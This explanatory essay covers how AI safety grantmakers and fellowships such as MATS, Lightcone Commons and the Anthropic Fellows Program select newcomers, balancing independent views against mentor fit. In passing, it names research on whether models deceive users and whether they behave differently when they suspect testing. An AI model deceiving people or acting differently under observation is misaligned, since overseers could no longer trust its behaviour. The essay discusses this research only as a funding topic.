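# What AI safety funders and fellowships select for: independent views or fit with an agenda

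## How newcomers to AI safety research get funded, and who decides

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. It includes technical work, such as finding out what happens inside a model or testing whether it deceives its users, as well as work on law and policy. Companies, universities and nonprofits employ people to do this research, but newcomers often start on a grant or a fellowship, and a fairly small number of people decide who gets one. Some of them say they want applicants who have their own account of the problem and of what would help, while others say they want applicants who can carry out a research programme that a more senior person has already worked out.

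Newcomers get funding in three main ways: grants to study or change careers, grants for their own projects, and fellowships under a mentor.

### Grants to study or change career

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected in May 2026 to make around $1 billion of AI grants that year with money from its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures. Its *Career development and transition funding* programme supports individuals through graduate degrees, unpaid internships, postdocs, professional certificates, online courses and independent study. There is no standard amount, so applicants submit their own budget, in half a page at most. The length of funding depends on what they want to do. The programme's examples include a software engineer who needs three months to gain security certificates, a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try some projects,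 and a professor taking a year's sabbatical.

Coefficient Giving's staff decide on applications and aim to do so within six weeks. Applicants don't have to persuade any particular researcher to take them on. In May 2026 the staff began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has its own career grants. That arrangement was to last several weeks, and Coefficient Giving kept the final say.

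These grants fund a person's next career step, so a change of plan doesn't mean the grant failed. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software startup, received funding to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but dropped that plan, with Coefficient Giving's support, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship. The internship became a full-time job.

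Applicants have to explain how the career they want could reduce catastrophic risk, not just which jobs it might open up. This requires a *theory of change*, an account of how a piece of work is supposed to lead, step by step, to lower risk from AI. Someone who wants to build tests for deception in AI models might argue that good tests would catch a deceptive model before release, that the company would then hold it back, and that fewer people would rely on a system they shouldn't trust. A sceptical reader can ask how each of these steps might fail.

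### Grants to independent researchers

An independent researcher lives on a grant while pursuing their own project, with no employer or supervisor. From 2017 until August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known source of such grants. It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Many went to new organisations and projects, but individuals received them too. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $35,000 for John Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that very different minds, including artificial ones, will settle on the same concepts for describing the world.

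The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately had part-time grantmakers choose these grants. Its announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, argues that people who spend most of their week running organisations or doing research are better placed to spot promising ideas that others overlook, because full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work itself. It also acknowledges that dedicated staff are very useful for getting through large numbers of small grants.

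The managers stopped for several reasons. Other funders had moved into the area since 2017, and the managers thought they had better uses for their time. For legal reasons, grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy also took the host charity disproportionate effort. These included some of the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead was most excited about, and he admitted to having adjusted which grants he would consider to suit the charity's operations.

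The managers chose to retire the name because, in their lead's view, the track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to seed a successor. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other projects, and the old managers would still decide who received it. Some planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and a new platform, Lightcone Commons.

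The successor at EA Funds is the Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Individuals can apply at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, a wider range than the old fund's average would suggest. EA Funds argued in the launch post that the field has plenty of ways to develop people but too few organisations to employ them, so it now most wants to fund people who are starting something new. Independent researchers remain eligible, but the fund may favour founders.

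It is too early to know how the new team chooses grantees. EA Funds promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked to be judged by these reports, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the fund as unevaluated and leaves it off the list of recommended programmes.

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), started Lightcone Commons in 2026. Instead of a single committee, it has evaluators who each rank the applications, and funders decide how much to trust each evaluator. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a $40,000 project, the first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore be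 enough to get a project funded, provided a funder trusts that evaluator. The LTFF expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with funders including the ARM Fund and the technology billionaires Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Most of the LTFF's applications were moved to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced in *The commons without the tragedy* that the first round's grants were settled. The second round should be decided in January 2027, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* on the blog thezvi. Individuals can also apply. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* offers them fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable, meaning that an existing charity takes responsibility for the grant. A reader who commented on the LTFF's closing announcement raised a fair worry that, in such a small field,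 many of the people who get money will be friends or former colleagues of the people giving it.

There are also smaller sources of funding. Manifund gives individual "regrantors" a budget to spend as they see fit. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants from 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant on average. Companies sometimes give computing instead of cash, which helps with experiments but not living expenses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download.

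In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, described a shift away from waiting for proposals and towards picking a gap in the field, headhunting a founder to fill it and helping that person get started. It had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this. Under this approach, the funder supplies much of the theory of change and looks for someone able to act on it. The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, takes applications from anyone because it expects a good share of its best grants to be for things it would never have thought to ask for.

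### Fellowships under a mentor

A mentored fellowship gives the newcomer a stipend, a supervisor and usually a topic. The main examples are MATS, a nonprofit programme that has run since late 2021, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that makes the Claude models.

MATS has run three fellowships a year since it added an autumn cohort in 2026. The cohort starting in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS pays those fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. Between the summer 2026 and summer 2027 fellowships, MATS raised the stipend from $15,000 to $19,200 and the computing budget from $12,000 to $24,000. About three quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work.

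MATS handles the first stage of admission centrally, but mentors largely make the later decision. It divides its fellows into streams, each a group working on one research agenda under one or more mentors. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or team pursues over years. For instance, one stream on MATS's Autumn 2026 page builds on *AI 2027*, a report with a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI. The stream's mentors want either more scenarios of that kind or work on how to influence the decisions that determine how the scenario unfolds. Mentors read the applications to their own stream, often interview or test applicants, and rank those they would take. Applicants also rank streams, and MATS makes offers by matching the two sets of rankings.

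*Mentor fit* is how closely an applicant's experience, interests and working style match what a particular mentor wants done. A former defence analyst who has run war games might suit the *AI 2027* stream better than a stronger programmer would, but might be of little use to a mentor who studies the insides of neural networks.

The Anthropic programme is longer, more generous and closer to a job. Anthropic planned it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 fellows have now taken part, and the term is four months. Anthropic pays about $15,000 a month for computing, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page gives the American stipend as $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over the term. Mentors pitch projects in line with the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. Anthropic tells applicants that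 it cares far more about their "ability to execute on research" than about credentials.

*Execution skill* is the ability to turn a given question into finished research. It includes coding, mathematics, running experiments and writing up the results. Suppose a mentor asks whether models behave better when they suspect that someone is testing them. A skilled fellow builds the experiment, runs it on several models, notices the flaw in the first version and finishes a paper by the end of the term. The fellow can do all of this without having thought of the question or even agreeing that it was the best one to ask.

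Some fellowships let fellows choose their topic. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, describes its seasonal fellows as doing a project "of their choice" in its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Nine months later, the equivalent sentence in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes the project as done "under expert guidance". The same fellowship could easily offer both choice and guidance.

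In August 2026, MATS opened the Residency, which is closer to an independent grant. It supports up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own agendas, and MATS warns that one of the Residency's three tracks doesn't suit anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda. But the Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so newcomers to research who apply to MATS are still applying to a mentor.

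### When views and fit compete

An *independent view* is a position on AI risk or research priorities that a person has reasoned out and can defend, whether or not most people in the field share it. Someone who works through the arguments and concludes that understanding the insides of models is the most urgent task has an independent view, even if half the field agrees. Repeating that conclusion because it was on a reading list doesn't count, and neither does taking a contrarian position without being able to answer basic objections.

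So an applicant can have their own view and also fit a mentor very well. For example, they may have thought hard about the problem, reached roughly the mentor's position and be able to code. Presumably all selectors would like such an applicant.

Independent views are also different from an independent working style, though people tend to call both "independence". MATS lists among the traits of fellows who do well an ability to work independently while seeking feedback, and a willingness to revise or abandon their initial ideas. A fellow can work unsupervised for three weeks on an agenda that came entirely from the mentor, while a fellow with a very unusual theory of change may need a meeting every other day to make progress. It is therefore worth checking which kind a programme means when it asks for "independence".

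When places or money are scarce, mentors and funders may have to choose between independent views and fit with an agenda. For example, a mentor with room for one more fellow might have two candidates. One has a careful argument that the mentor's agenda neglects the main danger, and wants to spend the fellowship working on that danger. The other has no settled opinion on the matter but has already built the kind of experiment the mentor needs. A grantmaker with a limited budget faces a similar choice between a proposal based on the applicant's own unfamiliar theory of change and a competent one in an area the funder already wants to support.

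After months of applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success, Pranjal Garg collected the projects offered by four fellowships to see which research the field was backing. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg writes that each project gives a glimpse of a senior researcher's agenda and sometimes allows an educated guess at their theory of change. Studying projects this way is a sensible way to find a compatible mentor, but it also lets applicants write the mentor's theory of change into an application without believing it. The two questions to examine are therefore whether an independent view or a good fit wins when they compete for the same place, and what the outcome teaches applicants.

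## The case for selecting people with their own views

People who want funders to select for independent views usually begin by pointing out how little anyone knows about making advanced AI safe. In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a programme at the London AI company Conjecture for new researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shimi explained the thinking behind Refine in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), arguing that the field needs far more people attacking the problem from different angles because "none of the current approaches appears to yield a full solution".

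Shimi thought mentored programmes couldn't supply this variety, because newcomers who learn the field from a mentor also pick up the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is, and then struggle to see it any other way. He described MATS as an "accelerated PhD" that produced more researchers for existing agendas.

A commenter on the post *How to turn money into AI safety?* called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet agree on which questions to ask or how to break the problem into parts. Another commenter concluded that lots of people should explore lots of directions, and that a standard curriculum or supervisor could do harm by locking everyone into the same way of seeing things.

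This argument depends on how good newcomers' ideas are, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a team working on an established approach has a 10% chance of solving some problem, and four extra people would raise that to 15%. If the four each pursue their own approach instead, and each approach has a separate 10% chance, the chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But newcomers' ideas may be much worse than established ones. If each has only a 1% chance, the total falls to about 13.5%, which is less than the 15% from joining the team. In this example, working separately is better if each newcomer's idea has more than about a 1.4% chance, which is still far below the established approach's 10%.

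Fellowships have grown since 2022, and researchers can now settle many questions by experiment. *How to turn money into AI safety?* argues that having one leader set the vision works much better for engineering problems, which divide neatly into parts, than for open-ended research. Some AI safety work now looks more like engineering, and for that work, someone who executes well may be exactly the right person to add to an existing research agenda.

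Still, nobody has shown that any current method would control a system far more capable than its makers, so the basic premise for selecting people with their own views holds. The field's growth may even strengthen it. When hundreds of fellows are working on agendas that senior researchers chose, adding one more makes little difference, and a person with a good, different idea becomes more valuable.

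Funders who want a variety of new ideas can also get them from established academics who have never worked on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, and announced 60 initial grantees. AISI and its partners have put together £27 million for this research.

### Judgment without a supervisor

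An independent researcher who picks a bad question may spend most of a year on it, while a fellow who does the same has a mentor who will probably notice within a few weeks. Shimi warned that people who start alone "will have trouble getting any feedback at all", because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any. A funder who pays someone to work alone therefore has good reason to look for a person who can spot their own mistakes.

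This argument is strong for independent grants but weak for mentored fellowships, where the mentor corrects the fellow. It also supports selecting for good judgment, which isn't quite the same as having a view, since some people with strong views cling to them. Shimi later listed the ability to "make mistakes and update" separately from the ability to come up with ideas among the traits an independent researcher needs.

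Funders could provide some of the missing supervision. *How to turn money into AI safety?* describes a hypothetical grantmaker who talks to an applicant every day for a week, spends four days checking whether the project is feasible, and then follows up weekly on how the money is being spent. The post acknowledges that a funder who did all this would be close to running a research organisation. Few funders could spend that much time on a $40,000 grant, so most have to rely on the applicant's judgment.

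### What a theory of change adds to a CV

A degree and two published papers are good evidence that someone can finish research, but weak evidence that they can tell an important question from a merely interesting one. *How to turn money into AI safety?* describes how funders who rely on credentials, past work and reputation end up choosing "safe bets", while an unknown person with a good idea can't get started. Asking applicants for a theory of change gives that person a chance, because they can write a good argument without having credentials.

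Applicants can also present arguments that aren't their own. Lightcone Commons warns that there are "very few reliable proxies" for the quality of a grant, and that even fewer are hard to game. Its evaluators see each application with a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Language models can now produce a competent theory of change in seconds, so a written application on its own is weaker evidence than it was in 2022.

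Answers to follow-up questions are much harder to fake. Someone who has reasoned their way to a view should be able to explain which step they trust least and what would change their mind. A funder who wants to select for independent thinking probably has to talk to applicants, which takes time.

### Open applications

EA Funds argues for open applications to its Transformative AI Fund on the grounds that funders can't commission an idea they haven't had. Coefficient Giving has moved towards picking a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it. EA Funds says this works well for ideas somebody already has in mind, but an open call also "finds projects nobody thought to ask for".

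An open application lets anyone apply with their own project, usually at any time. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund particularly wanted to preserve a well-known place where people could apply "without needing an introduction". Timing also matters, because someone who can't get funding quickly may give up the project and start a PhD or take a secure job.

The premise is true almost by definition, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. A funder that names a problem and leaves the solution open will also attract ideas it hasn't thought of. Only an open call can bring in a problem the funder has overlooked. How often such a proposal turns out to be among the best is an empirical question, and so far EA Funds has said what it expects but has offered no results.

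Funders also need grantmakers who can recognise good ideas, which is why the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers with other jobs in the field. For its new full-time team, EA Funds advertised for a grantmaker who knows AI "well enough to have your own views on it".

The number of applications is also a problem, probably most of all for unfamiliar ideas, which take longer to understand. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme, which isn't limited to AI, received 654 applications and funded 42. Some of the ideas it turned down were great, but the organisers couldn't look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote on his blog thezvi that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a first filter.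 Evaluators were expected to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He usually spent longer and still felt short of time.

### How the S-Process lets one enthusiast decide

A committee may well vote down an unusual proposal even after reading it carefully. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", divides money among projects without requiring the evaluators to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to recommend grants for Jaan Tallinn to make, and Lightcone Commons has adopted it for a wider group of funders.

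Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each project, which normally falls as the project gets more money. Funders make the same kind of estimate for the evaluators. A funder might want to send the first $1 million through one evaluator, then divide the rest between two. The software repeatedly takes each evaluator in turn and puts a little of their share towards the project they value most at that point. Evaluators can argue with each other and change their estimates, but they can't veto a project.

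Suppose a funder has $120,000 and trusts three evaluators equally, so each directs $40,000. Four projects each need $40,000. The evaluators score each project out of 10 for the good a dollar would do there. For simplicity, the score stays the same until the project is fully funded.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for deception in models | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Introductory course | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7.7 |
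| Repeat of a known experiment | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Unfamiliar mathematical approach | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |

A committee that chose projects by their average rating would fund the test, the course and the repeat experiment, and then run out of money. Under the S-Process, Ana's $40,000 goes to the mathematical approach and Ben's and Chloe's combined $80,000 pays for the test and the course, so the repeat experiment gets nothing, even though everyone quite liked it.

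The funder still has a lot of control. If they trusted Ana with only $10,000 and gave the other two $55,000 each, the mathematical approach would get $10,000, and the repeat experiment would get the $30,000 left over after the test and the course.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that the system tends to "favor funding things that at least one Recommender [evaluator] is excited to fund". The 2025 round allows a rough comparison with averaging, because the fund added a simulated evaluator that used the average of all twelve human evaluators' estimates. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 57 got no money from the simulated evaluator. Those 57 include about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and about $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into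 AI safety. In both cases, more than 95% of the money came from a single group of three evaluators.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the simulated evaluator had only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million to direct. With a bigger budget, it would presumably have funded many of the 57. It also gave some money to all three recommendations listed under the names of individual researchers (John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor), so their work had broader support than that of a lone enthusiast.

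When a funder relies on enthusiasts, the highest score will often be a mistake, because with enough evaluators somebody will overrate almost any project. This may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but it is much less so when a project could do harm, since nobody can block it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publicly disown a recommendation. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, but the company was still recommended for $667,000.

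The choice of evaluators also limits the range of views. Oliver Habryka personally picks the evaluators for Lightcone Commons unless a funder brings their own. At launch, he had confirmed seven for the first round. Two were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two, including Habryka, managed the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant whose views are unusual even among these people may not find an enthusiastic evaluator.

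### Refine

Refine was an attempt to select people for their unusual ideas and help them develop their own agendas. It concentrated on conceptual alignment research, which involves working out what the problem is and what a solution might look like, mostly without experiments. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and its only cohort ran for three months from August 2022.

Shimi wanted applicants who, in order of priority, were "relentlessly resourceful", had access to "weird and different ideas and frames", and understood the alignment problem. He rejected the common belief that they needed to know all the earlier literature or have a machine learning background. He chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot independently, and one was fairly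 new to it.

The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If an idea could not be developed further, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise, they pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor because he wanted to give feedback on any approach without steering people towards an agenda.

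Shimi wanted Refine to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the cohort finished, he judged that none of the five participants had met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

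Refine's participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and Shimi found some of them exciting. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he also acknowledged some negative feedback. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

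Shimi partly blamed his recruitment. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, from which AI safety already drew many of its people, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist that way. He also thought he should have pushed harder for people who wanted to start immediately, could cope with the strain of independent research, had ideas of their own and could change their minds. Most participants did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

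The teaching also strayed from the programme's aim of protecting newcomers from a mentor's assumptions. It consisted mostly of discussions of two of Shimi's own concepts and feedback on ideas. He now thought participants should have started by surveying existing work broadly and finding as many flaws as possible in current accounts of alignment.

He also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers to find new directions, which he wrote leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought his time was better spent working on that question himself. He praised MATS for training conceptual researchers and planned no second cohort.

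Five people over three months is far too small a sample to show that selecting for independent views fails. Shimi also set an extremely high bar, since very few researchers in any field produce a radically new agenda that quickly. The more useful lesson is that a funder who wants unusual thinkers but recruits from the usual places will probably get people who have read the same things and reach similar conclusions.

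### Old mistakes and small grants

Experienced researchers object that a newcomer's original idea is often one that somebody has already tried and abandoned. Shimi's wish for an early tour of existing work suggests that he had run into a similar problem. One of the commenters who favoured exploring many directions added that breadth works best for people with good intuitions about what is promising. He compared newcomers to novice programmers, who may learn more by following one approach to the end than by thinking up several.

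The usual reply is that a small grant is a cheap test. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. It expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional big success making up for the rest. Forty grants of that size cost $1 million, so a single grant that led to work worth more than that would justify the total even if the other 39 failed. *How to turn money into AI safety?* compares small grants to a portfolio of risky shares, which is a sensible investment as long as the shares don't all fall together.

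That condition may not hold, because newcomers who have taken the same courses and read the same posts are likely to make the same mistakes, and forty of their projects could fail for the same reason. Besides money, a grant takes months of the researcher's time, and somebody has to read the results carefully enough to learn from them.

An even cheaper test is to have the applicant talk to someone who knows the earlier attempts. If the applicant doesn't know that the idea has failed before, an hour's conversation may save the $25,000. If they do know and can explain what has changed, perhaps because today's models make a once impossible experiment easy, the earlier failure is no longer a good reason to turn them down.

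## The case for selecting on mentor fit and execution skill

People who favour selecting for fit and skill emphasise that senior researchers with time to supervise newcomers are scarce, even if good ideas may be too. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical AI safety organisations. More funding doesn't remove this bottleneck, because each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well.

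Fellows at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, so a 12-week fellowship may include only about 12 hours of meetings. Suppose a mentor has spent three years testing whether models deceive their users. A fellow who joins that work can start from the mentor's working code, and the mentor can recognise a strange result as a bug that the last two fellows also ran into. If the fellow instead brings their own mathematical theory, the mentor may spend the first four hours working out what it claims and still be unable to tell whether it is any good.

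When MATS asked its mentors in winter 2023–24 what they got out of mentoring, common answers included helping new researchers and advancing their own projects. A mentor who had to supervise unrelated work would not advance their own projects by doing so, and might not volunteer.

But mentors' limited time is a reason to match fellows to a mentor's expertise, not opinions. For example, a fellow who thinks a mentor's tests for deception miss the most dangerous kinds can still use the same code and methods, and the mentor is unusually well placed to judge the criticism.

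### Why skill is easier to test

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described selection as "something like a service to mentors" in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He prefers tests that are as close as possible to the job. For instance, Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks, has applicants spend ten hours on a small research project and present what they found. They choose the topic and can use AI. According to a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda relies heavily on this task and holds no interviews. Other streams use rougher measures, such as CVs and the CodeSignal programming test.

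It takes much longer to judge whether a newcomer's view of the whole problem is any good than to judge how well they execute. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety. Most of those who discussed how to spot a strong original thinker favoured long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. The MATS team called such people "extremely difficult" to identify in advance. They thought good experimentalists were much easier to identify, because if two people have spent equal time in academia, the one with more papers of the same quality is probably better.

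Those conversations would take a lot of expert time. Kidd said MATS had recently accepted about 7% of applicants to particular streams. At that rate, a cohort of 100 means roughly 1,400 applicants. If three experts each spent four hours talking to every applicant, that would take 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Talking to only 200 applicants would still take 2,400 hours, and those hours would come from people who already have too little time to mentor.

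But a skill that is easy to measure isn't necessarily important, and AI is changing which skills matter. Organisations told MATS in late 2025 that they expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Experienced engineers were getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Speed on a coding test is therefore becoming a worse guide to how useful someone will be.

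Nanda's task should hold up better, because applicants have to decide what is worth investigating. It tests some of the judgment that people who favour independent views look for. But an applicant can find something interesting inside a network without any idea whether studying networks will make AI safer.

### What employers ask for

Most fellows hope to get a job afterwards, so programmes have good reason to train the people employers want. Using the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments and open up new research directions; one example they gave was Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment theorist. "Iterators" run experiments, learn from the results and quickly run better ones. "Amplifiers" know enough about research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

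A connector needs an independent view, while an iterator can do well on execution skill alone, at least at first. Few people are purely one type, and the MATS team expected that iterators with enough experience would also fit many connector roles.

Safety teams at the big AI companies wanted iterators most, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most. Their founders were usually connectors pursuing their own ideas, who had little need for another connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Several people hiring for such roles had noticed that researchers with a strong vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked for people who were easy to work with and left the vision to existing leaders.

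An interviewer who asked whether one organisation could use another "big ideas" person was told that the ideas "would have to be really good". In 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone wants to be an "ideas guy" but very few people want to hire one. He thought it would be "strictly counterproductive" for a strong iterator to drop their experiments and try to invent a new paradigm, because the field already has promising directions that need more people. He added that it would be bad if everyone worked on those directions.

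Funders of independent researchers also told the MATS interviewers that they would rather see more proposals in a few established directions than "a profusion of speculative new agendas". This is surprising, since an independent grant is the obvious way to support someone whose ideas don't fit anywhere else. The funders' preference suggests that newcomers who work without a supervisor still have to fit an agenda.

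A commenter on the 2024 findings objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a serious problem with using the interviews to decide whom to train, because an organisation with an agenda will ask for people to carry it out, and the interviews can't include organisations that future connectors might found. The MATS team acknowledged that it had deliberately said little about the talent needed to start new organisations.

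Another commenter said that each extra person on the same research direction probably adds less than the last. A MATS team member replied that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. He thought most agendas could absorb more than 100 iterators if they had the managers and the money. That is a good answer for anyone who thinks the agendas are worth pursuing, but having many experiments to run doesn't show that they are the right ones.

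When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with its 23 interviews, technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators. But most interviewees expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, also suggested that training people who can set agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones. He described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

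Kidd suggests that a different type, the amplifier, is in shortest supply. On the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026, he called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of efforts to grow the field. The two forecasts differ somewhat, but neither supports selecting for coding speed alone.

In the late-2025 interviews, employers said that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or an *endorsement* from someone the employer already trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This also supports selecting for fit, because a mentor who knows the fellow's research area can give a much more informative reference than one who spent the fellowship trying to follow an unfamiliar idea.

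### The chain of trust

Selecting on fit makes sense only if the mentors have good agendas, so somebody has to choose the mentors. MATS calls its method a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their specific projects. MATS oversees each step, but its staff don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety.

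For the winter 2024–25 MATS fellowship, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations.

The advisors mostly rated people in fields they knew, and the median applicant received four ratings. Advisors scored each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows the applicant should have, and declared any conflict of interest. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more, and some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to counter biases that might remain among the advisors. For neglected areas, staff paid particular attention to specialists' ratings.

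The S-Process funded the hypothetical mathematical approach because Ana was enthusiastic about it, but its average was only 4.7, below even MATS's lower cut-off. It would have a chance at MATS only if Ana was the specialist and MATS thought the area was neglected.

The accepted mentors were spread unevenly across MATS's five research tracks:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
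|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit harm from untrustworthy ones. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Agency research is mostly theory about how goal-directed systems behave and interact. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside models.

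Interpretability researchers were the largest group of mentor applicants and the least likely to be accepted. That doesn't necessarily mean they were worse, because MATS had announced after the winter 2023–24 fellowship that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and introduce an advisory board to help choose mentors. The accepted interpretability mentors also had more fellows each, averaging about 2.6 compared with 2.1 for evaluations mentors.

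The selection of mentors therefore largely settled which agendas a newcomer could fit before any mentor read a fellowship application. Someone whose interests matched those of one of the 17 rejected interpretability researchers had to suit another mentor or go elsewhere. Someone whose view matched no stream was in a worse position, however well they argued for it. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, so a newcomer with a new idea in that field depended heavily on that advisor's opinion and on MATS's wish for variety.

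Supporters of fit can reply that somebody has to judge which agendas deserve more people, and that experienced researchers are better at this than newcomers. A programme can also get its variety from its mentors. Kidd compares MATS to an index fund, saying that "we adopt a bunch of different theories of change as valid". If 38 mentors pursue many different approaches, a cohort can explore widely even if every fellow only carries out a mentor's plan. This partly answers the demand for many separate attempts at the problem, although all the attempts have to come from people senior enough to mentor.

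A commenter on the MATS account doubted that outsiders could trust the chain on the evidence provided. The commenter argued that MATS should name its advisors, because knowing how many had worked at an AI company or were interested in a certain field was not very informative. MATS replied that anonymity let advisors be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and doesn't have a great record, and suggested naming the advisors who agreed to be named.

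MATS later published ten of the 12 names, including Nanda, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. For summer 2025 it added five more, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five Refine participants.

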